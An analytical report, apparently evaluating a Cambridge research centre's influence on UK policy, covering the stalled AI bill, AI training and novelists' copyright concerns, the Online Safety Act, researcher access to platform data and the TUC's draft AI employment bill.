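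They argued that businesses and the public would reject AI they could not trust, and that binding rules would build that trust. The evidence in their brief is mixed. Many organisations had banned staff from using generative AI for fear of data leaks, which supports the argument. But ChatGPT had reached 100 million users faster than TikTok, and some remote workers were using it secretly, so distrust evidently doesn't stop everyone.

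The argument also treats accountability as a means to productivity. Glenster and Gilbert say they consider only the risks that hinder it. A law designed to raise productivity might protect people only as far as AI adoption requires. The centre's original case against unaccountable companies is stronger because it applies even when customers are happy with the product.

Britain still has no government AI bill. Labour's election manifesto promised rules for "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models, and the 2024 King's Speech, which sets out planned legislation, reflected that promise. No bill followed (Stephenson Harwood, *AI regulation in the UK*). In November 2025, Hersey reported in *No UK AI bill timeline until copyright discussion complete, minister says* that the government thought it premature even to discuss a date before it had finished its work on copyright.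 The King's Speech of May 2026 also left out an AI bill (IAPP, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, 2026). When peers asked about AI legislation in the House of Lords on 16 July 2026, the minister pointed to a general bill on regulation for growth.

Pressure for a law has since come mainly from fears about very advanced AI. In September the government declined to support a bill by the MP Alex Sobel to ban developing superintelligent systems. However, Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that it was considering narrower measures on national security. A month later Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described the government as struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

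On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree to always keep humans in control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek this agreement through its G20 presidency in 2027 before it introduces a domestic law. Glenster and Gilbert had quoted the opposite advice from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which thought international agreements were unlikely to make AI safer unless strong domestic rules supported them.

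A bill might eventually follow, but it could be quite different from the one the centre wanted. Labour promised rules for a few developers, whereas Glenster and Gilbert also had in mind the many firms that use those developers' models. They deliberately left the debate about superintelligence to others.

### Web scraping and the novel

The copyright question that held up the bill is about training data, much of which developers gather by web scraping, using software to copy web pages in bulk. In 2023–24 the centre sent evidence to the ICO, the data protection regulator, urging it to clarify the legal basis for large-scale scraping. Glenster and Gilbert had already pointed out that data protection principles apply even when information is public. Because data protection law protects the people a page is about and copyright protects whoever wrote it, a company could comply with one law while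 breaking the other.

Clementine Collett studied writers' views on AI. The centre announced her project in *Research Fellow Clementine Collett awarded a 'Bridging Responsible AI Divides' (BRAID) Fellowship* (2024), and her report appeared in November 2025 in partnership with the Institute for the Future of Work. According to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, Collett anonymously surveyed 258 published novelists and 74 industry insiders (32 literary agents and 42 people working in fiction publishing) between February and May 2025. She also ran focus groups and interviews around the country and held a forum in Cambridge.

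Neither the university's account nor Collett's summary in *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (2025) explains how she recruited the respondents. Writers with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer, so it is safest to apply the percentages only to these 258 novelists, although the university's headline refers to half of all novelists in the UK.

Of the novelists surveyed, 39 per cent said generative AI had already reduced their income, and 59 per cent said they knew that companies had trained models on their work without permission or payment. Eighty-five per cent expected AI to reduce their future income, and 51 per cent thought it likely to replace their work entirely. The university put the 51 per cent figure in its headline, but the reported losses are better evidence of harm than the expectations.

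These figures are still the novelists' own estimates, and the published summaries do not mention any check against earnings records. Respondents blamed competition from AI-generated books, imitations on sale under their names, and the loss of freelance work such as copywriting and translation. Many novelists depend on this freelance work because the median British author earned only £7,000 in 2022. Some of the 39 per cent may therefore have lost income without selling fewer novels.

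The 59 per cent figure is harder to interpret. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey* reports on a poll of 13,574 members of the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects fees on writers' behalf. Of those polled, 77 per cent did not know whether anyone had used their work to train AI. The two surveys reached different groups of writers, so both results may be accurate, but most authors cannot check unless developers disclose which works they used.

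Four in five of Collett's respondents agreed that AI benefits parts of society, and a third of the novelists used it, mainly for tasks such as looking up information. But respondents objected to the terms on which developers used their work, and 86 per cent preferred an opt-in system, in which a developer must obtain permission and pay before using a work. Almost half of the novelists wanted a writers' union or society to handle licences collectively, which would spare developers from negotiating with thousands of individuals.

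Collett also calls for detailed disclosure of training data, because authors cannot charge for a use they don't know about. Beyond copyright, she wants AI-free creative writing programmes in schools and funding for writers from underrepresented groups. In January 2026 Neff chaired a meeting of 20 writers, publishers, parliamentarians and other experts to put such principles into practice. According to the Institute for the Future of Work's *AI, Copyright, and the Future of the Novel* (2026), participants asked for sample licences, and some thought an AI bill could require disclosure. One participant observed that companies claim they cannot identify their training data but have produced this information when courts pressed them.

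The publisher Pan Macmillan answered the report in an open letter, *Response to Dr Clementine Collett's report*. In it, Lloyd, who leads the company's work on AI, supported opt-in licensing and described the company's lobbying against a weaker copyright regime. She also defended the company's use of AI for marketing and market analysis, and offered support to authors who choose to write with AI. She told authors that the company's interests were "entirely aligned" with theirs.

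Publishers and authors are largely on the same side over copyright. But the novelist Tracy Chevalier, responding to the same report, feared that publishers would choose AI-written books because they would not have to pay anyone an advance or royalties. Lloyd replied that Pan Macmillan publishes "human stories, by human writers", but did not explain how it would share licence fees with those writers. She also wrote that 86 per cent of respondents "would opt-in" to a licensing market. Those respondents had preferred a system that required their permission, which they could still refuse to give.

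### The case for a copyright exception

In December 2024 the UK government proposed letting AI developers train on copyright works unless the owner opted out. Supporters think this would bring AI development to Britain. The government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that developers often train models where copyright law is most flexible, and lists the United States, the EU and Japan as places where training without a licence is lawful, or arguably so, under certain conditions. If British law is stricter, companies can train elsewhere, and British writers may still receive nothing. Supporters add that universities and scientists would benefit as well as technology companies.

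The Tony Blair Institute's *Rebooting Copyright* describes a copyright exception with an opt-out as a good starting point, because it would allow AI development while giving owners more control over their data. The institute admits this would be hard to enforce and wants reliable opt-out tools and more openness from developers. Some in the AI and research sectors thought even this proposal was too strict to be internationally competitive. Encompass' *Copyright Is becoming industrial policy* reports that the US government later went further. In September 2026, the Justice Department asked a court to treat the training of language models as fair use, which needs no licence, and warned that a stricter rule would slow science and weaken national security.

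The centre had opposed the British proposal in a February 2025 report with the same two Cambridge partners. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Government's proposed 'opt-out' model for training AI* (2025) gives the report's main economic objection, that nobody had shown copyright reform would increase investment. ai@cam (2025) adds the concern that offshore companies could scrape British art and reuse it endlessly.

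Those offshore companies complicate the centre's programme. If Britain mostly uses models built abroad, as the 2023 brief advised, a British rule on training will not apply to most of the models it uses. Stability AI, which Glenster and Gilbert profiled as a possible British leader in foundation models, trained its models on computers in the United States. Getty Images failed to persuade the High Court in 2025 that Stability AI had infringed its copyright in Britain, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed Getty's appeal in November 2026.

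Parliament could still make disclosure a condition of selling a model in Britain, wherever the company trained it. PPC Land's *Lords demand AI firms disclose training data or face UK licensing freeze* reports that in March 2026 a House of Lords committee called for a legal duty on developers to be open about training. The committee also recommended that Britain develop its own models that respect copyright by default, according to the Museums Association's *Cultural industries must be protected from ‘danger’ of generative AI, says report* (2026). Writers would then have a developer they could pursue under British law, but building the models would bring the expense that Glenster and Gilbert had warned against.

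Later that month the government gave up its preference for the opt-out. Most of the 11,520 responses to its consultation had opposed it, many of them based on template letters from campaigns. The government also conceded that it had "limited and uncertain evidence" of how copyright affects AI in Britain. The Cambridge researchers had made much the same point a year earlier, but so many others had also objected that it is impossible to isolate the researchers' influence.

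Collett's proposals have not become policy either. The government will not change copyright law until it is confident of the results, and it is leaving licensing to the market for now. It plans to develop best practice on disclosure with the industry. Its reply to the Lords committee did not significantly change this position, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, called for a legal duty to disclose training data, and the government answered in August 2026 that it was considering the idea.

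By October Caroline Dinenage, the chair of the Commons culture committee, was asking which minister was in charge. In her letter, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), she also asked when the government would publish its review of how creators can control their work online, and when it would start a consultation, planned for the summer, on AI copies of people's voices and faces.

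## Building the capacity for democratic oversight

Caroline Dinenage could put these questions to ministers because she chairs a parliamentary committee. Most people affected by AI have no such position, and even committees may lack the knowledge or data to question a technology company well. Democratic oversight therefore depends on lawmakers who understand AI systems, outsiders who can obtain evidence about them, and a say for the people they affect, and the centre has worked on all three.

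### A workshop for Parliament

In autumn 2021 a joint committee of MPs and peers was examining the draft Online Safety Bill, which would make social media companies and search engines responsible for protecting their users. According to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, the committee's chair, Damian Collins, and its clerk asked the centre to co-host a workshop. The two-hour event took place on Zoom on 13 October. Only eight of the 32 attendees were MPs or peers. Another eight came from outside organisations, and the rest were officials, parliamentary staff and the centre's own team. Match Group, which runs dating apps, was the only technology company there.

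The discussion was about "safety by design", the idea that companies should build protection into a product instead of waiting to remove harmful posts. A platform could, for example, stop adult strangers from messaging children. The draft Bill did not define the term. Ann Kristin Glenster's summary of the discussion, published by the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (2021), describes an "information gap" among parliamentarians about the effects that companies, charities and others expected from the Bill.

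The experts also left some questions unanswered. When committee members asked whether the Bill needed a definition of harm, nobody answered directly. When the MP Debbie Abrahams asked whether the enforcement provisions would work, the industry participants did not answer. Glenster suspected that they preferred flexible standards to tougher enforcement. Mary Aiken, a professor of cyberpsychology, replied that it would also be difficult to prove in court that a platform had caused the harm. The workshop could not settle these points, but it showed the committee where the Bill was weak while there was still time to change it.

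Glenster's summary recommended a clear definition of harm, clearly defined powers for Ofcom (the communications regulator), and product tests before and after launch. It also recommended treating different age groups under 18 separately, involving marginalised groups in writing the codes of conduct, and giving outsiders access to platform data. Several participants wanted to rely on international industry standards. The centre objected that the bodies writing those standards do not answer to voters, and warned that "'flexibility' undermines accountability", because a regulator can hardly enforce a flexible rule.

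The centre later said that the committee had taken up many of its recommendations, including those on definitions, the regulator's powers and marginalised groups. Accounts of the committee's December 2021 report support this claim for the first two. *Further reflections on the Joint Committee report* (Kinsella, 2022) describes a proposal to replace the clause on legal but harmful material. According to the IET's *Parliamentarians call for major changes to Online Safety Bill*, the committee also wanted Ofcom to have more power to investigate, audit and fine companies, and to write mandatory codes.

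The Online Safety Act, which became law in October 2023, reflects some of this. Its opening section names safety by design as an aim. Woodhouse (2026) explains in *The Online Safety Act* that companies must act proactively against a list of priority offences and keep children away from certain material, such as posts that encourage suicide or eating disorders. These duties are more definite than an undefined duty to prevent harm. Ofcom issues codes of practice on how to comply. However, the Act required only a report on outside access to data.

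Five years after the workshop, Collins testified before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which was examining whether the Act worked. Ofcom had recently found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the duties to protect them took effect. In *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), Collins blamed Ofcom's narrow reading of its powers. Ofcom holds that platforms have no duty to scan proactively for illegal content, while he reads the Act as requiring them to prevent access to it. Lorna Woods, a law professor who had helped persuade ministers to base the law on a general duty of care, observed that Ofcom had concentrated on measures the Act mentions explicitly, such as age checks.

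This is close to the problem the centre had warned of in 2021. But the former culture secretary Jeremy Wright still defended the flexible approach, arguing that a fixed list of rules goes out of date almost as soon as it is written. He thought the regulator should use the Act more boldly. If he is right, informing lawmakers while they draft a law is not enough, because its effect also depends heavily on how the regulator later interprets it.

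### Evidence that the platforms hold

Gina Neff repeatedly told the workshop that regulators and researchers could not judge whether companies obeyed the law without access to their data. Born in Bradford, a long-running health research programme, shows why researchers need that access. It asks children how much time they spend online each day. Two children may both answer "three hours" when one has watched football clips and the other has watched videos about self-harm. Megan Wood, who works with the programme's data, complains in *Social Media Data Access to Reduce Online Harms* (Orben, Dommett and colleagues, 2026) that only the platform has a full record of this difference. In the same report, Katharine Dommett, a professor of digital politics, says that researchers cannot establish such basic facts as who is active in an election campaign online.

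Researchers used to get much of their data through APIs, which let their software request it directly from a platform. Access became harder when Twitter, now X, withdrew free access for academics in 2023 and Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle the following year, according to *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Letter to UK Government* put Twitter's new price at $42,000 a month.

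As drafted, the Online Safety Bill gave Ofcom two years to report on how researchers might obtain data. Neff joined more than 40 charities, campaigners and academics in objecting to this in May 2022. In June 2023 the centre coordinated its own letter, *Data access in the Online Safety Bill*, with 20 signatories. The signatories asked the government to support amendments from three peers, including Lord Clement-Jones, who had attended the workshop. The amendments would have let Ofcom give approved researchers access to platforms' internal data under a binding code of practice.

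The signatories argued that without outside researchers, regulators were asking companies "to mark their own homework". They also feared that British academics would leave for the European Union, whose Digital Services Act already provided for researchers' access. Ofcom could adapt a code that European researchers and most platforms had already agreed on.

Parliament passed the Act without these powers. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* later added section 154A to the Online Safety Act, under which the Secretary of State "may by regulations require" platforms to provide information for independent research into online safety. The regulations could set up an application process, impose fines on companies that refuse, and create a new body to run the scheme. But the minister does not have to make regulations and has no deadline, so section 154A does not help researchers turned away by platforms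 until a minister uses it.

The section has been fully in force since August 2025. Before making regulations, the minister must consult Ofcom, the Information Commissioner, platforms and researchers, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the first set. According to Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026), the government admitted in March 2026 that it had not yet published a consultation. Orben and colleagues saw "little visible progress" in June, and in September Boutopoulou listed governance, funding and technical design among the decisions still to be made.

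Orben and Dommett, who both signed the centre's letter, now lead the main effort to make those decisions easier. They chaired an independent taskforce set up by Smart Data Research UK, a publicly funded data programme. Smart Data Research UK's *Final report* (2026) sets out the taskforce's three proposals:

- Clearer legal guidance on web scraping for research in the public interest.
- A standard way for people to donate their own platform records to researchers.
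- An independent body, established by law, to approve researchers and manage secure access to data.

The proposal on scraping is in some tension with the centre's earlier evidence to the ICO. A blanket restriction on scraping that protected people from AI developers would also stop academics from collecting political posts. The taskforce avoids this problem by asking for guidance specific to public-interest research and, later, a legal safe harbour for it.

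Companies object to wider access. The Disruptive Competition Project's sceptical commentary, *Researcher access under the Online Safety Act*, calls the scope of "online safety matters" potentially very broad and describes a fraught start to the European scheme. At the workshop, Tracey Breeden of Match Group warned that disclosing too much would help people who want to cause harm. Wider access also poses a privacy risk, though the 2025 Act forbids regulations that would breach data protection law. These concerns are good reasons to vet researchers and keep sensitive data in secure systems, but they don't justify letting companies choose who studies them.

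Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reports that a court rejected the three companies' claim that Ofcom's requests for data on content moderation were too burdensome. Ofcom can therefore obtain evidence that independent researchers still cannot, and outsiders have little means of checking its conclusions.

### A draft law for people at work

The centre's most concrete attempt to give affected people a say was a draft law on AI at work. The Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, began the project in September 2023 and published the draft as the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill on 18 April 2024.

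Accounts of the centre's role differ. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Draft law calls for protections at work when employers use AI* (2024) describes the *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill* as co-produced by the TUC, the centre and the AI Law Consultancy at Cloisters, a set of barristers' chambers. The TUC's page for the Bill lists the barristers Robin Allen and Dee Masters as its drafters and the centre as having helped with administration. This slightly understates the centre's role, because Neff co-chaired the advisory committee with the TUC's Kate Bell, and centre staff gathered written contributions from the committee's members. The committee met three times and included unions, academics, campaign groups and legislators. The centre therefore mainly contributed by bringing these groups together to advise on a Bill that Allen and Masters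 drafted.

Most of the Bill's duties apply when an employer uses AI in "high-risk decision-making", which, according to Bird & Bird's *Employment Legal Update featured in the Global Gambling Monthly Roundup*, means decisions with potential legal or other significant consequences for employees, workers or jobseekers. Employers would have to assess the risks and consult staff before using such a system. Workers could ask for an explanation of a decision and for a human to reconsider it. Prospect's *TUC launches draft AI Bill to ensure worker voice on AI* (2024) adds that the Bill contains a right to disconnect from work and rights for trade unions.

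Suppose a delivery company wants software that scores its drivers and recommends whom to dismiss. Losing a job is a significant consequence, so the company would have to consult the drivers first. They might point out that the software counts time spent helping disabled customers as delay. If the company went ahead and the software recommended dismissing one driver, she could ask why. She might learn that her score fell because of late deliveries in August, and reply that roadworks had closed her usual route. A manager would then have to reconsider the decision. Software that only corrects spelling in the company's emails to her would not count as high-risk.

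An employer could object that this covers too much. Shift planning, recruitment and performance reviews can all have significant consequences, and Bird & Bird note that many gambling and games companies already use AI in their internal processes. Consultation takes time, and a small firm that buys its software may not be able to explain how it works. That last point also supports the Bill, since a firm that cannot explain a system has a weak case for dismissing people based on its output. But the cost of assessing many minor systems is a fair concern. The TUC (2024) argued that principles such as consultation and transparency have almost universal support, but employers can accept these principles and still resist a legal duty to follow them.

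The Bill has not become law. It had no government backing, according to Linklaters' *What might AI regulation in the UK workplace look like?*, though the firm thought it could prove influential. Parliament has since changed the law on automated decisions through section 80 of the 2025 Act, which took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Magrath's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The section lets organisations make significant decisions solely by automated means in more situations than before, provided they inform the person and allow her to contest the decision and obtain human intervention.

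Those safeguards would apply to the driver if the software dismissed her by itself, but not if a manager gave its recommendation meaningful consideration and then dismissed her. The TUC's Bill also covers decisions in which AI plays only a part. Section 80 doesn't give the driver and her colleagues a right to be consulted before their employer introduces the software. That right was the part of the Bill closest to democratic oversight.

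### Beside the summit

Work was also the centre's main theme at the AI Fringe, a week of public events held around the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. While ministers met technology companies and foreign governments, the Fringe brought together civil society groups, academics and industry. Neff moderated one panel on AI and the future of work and spoke on another. According to the centre, she told the radio presenter Andrew Marr that AI tools were already creating problems for jobs and families that the summit was not necessarily addressing.

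Her criticism was about priorities, and it holds even if more advanced systems are dangerous. A government can regulate powerful new models and software used to dismiss workers at the same time. The Fringe publicized neglected subjects, but its participants had no vote on the summit's agenda. Neff came closer to policy decisions in January 2024, when she took part in a consultation with the technology secretary on the government's AI white paper. In its response to the white paper, the government confirmed that it had no plans to legislate on AI.

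Neff chairs the strategy group of Responsible AI UK, a £31 million research programme and founding partner of the Fringe. By March 2024 the programme had put £1.8 million into short projects and £300,000 into international partnerships. This pays for more people who can study AI independently of the companies, but it does not give them access to company data. For the misinformation project AI4TRUST, Stefanie Felsberger observed a leading European fact-checking organisation to find out what existing tools lacked, which should help the project build something useful. The project should be judged by whether fact-checkers keep using its tools after the European funding ends.

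### Measuring influence

Events, submissions and media appearances show only how active the centre was, and its attendance figures need particular care. Of the more than 4,000 attendances in 2023–24, only about 800 were at events the centre hosted, and most of the rest were at events where its staff were among the speakers.

A recommendation that reappears in an official report is weak evidence of the centre's influence if many others also made it. Perrin, Woods and Walsh (2021), in *Carnegie UK responds to the report of the Joint Committee*, count more than 230 written submissions to the online safety committee, over 50 witnesses and four roundtables. The committee acknowledged the centre's workshop at the start of its report, which shows that members valued it but not that it changed any clause. A specific request, such as different rules for different age groups, would be easier to trace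 through successive drafts than a general call for clear definitions. Interviews with the committee's members and clerks could then establish whose evidence changed their minds. Some members may have learned little from the workshop, since Collins had already chaired the Commons committee on digital policy and Baroness Kidron had long campaigned for children's safety online.

It is also hard to tell how much the centre contributed on data access. More than 25 organisations and individuals had already backed the amendments when the centre wrote its letter, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate organised another letter asking for the same powers. At most, the centre can claim a share in a joint campaign that failed in 2023 and partly succeeded two years later. Orben and Dommett were established researchers who might have led the taskforce even if they had not signed the letter. The centre's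 contribution to the TUC's Bill is much easier to document, because the TUC itself describes it, but the Bill has not changed the law.

The centre could make its influence easier to judge by recording, before a project starts, which decision it hopes to change and who will make it. It could go back to those people afterwards, including the ones who said no. The outcome would be simple to check for data access, where the centre could see whether a minister makes the regulations and whether a researcher then obtains data that a platform had refused to hand over.
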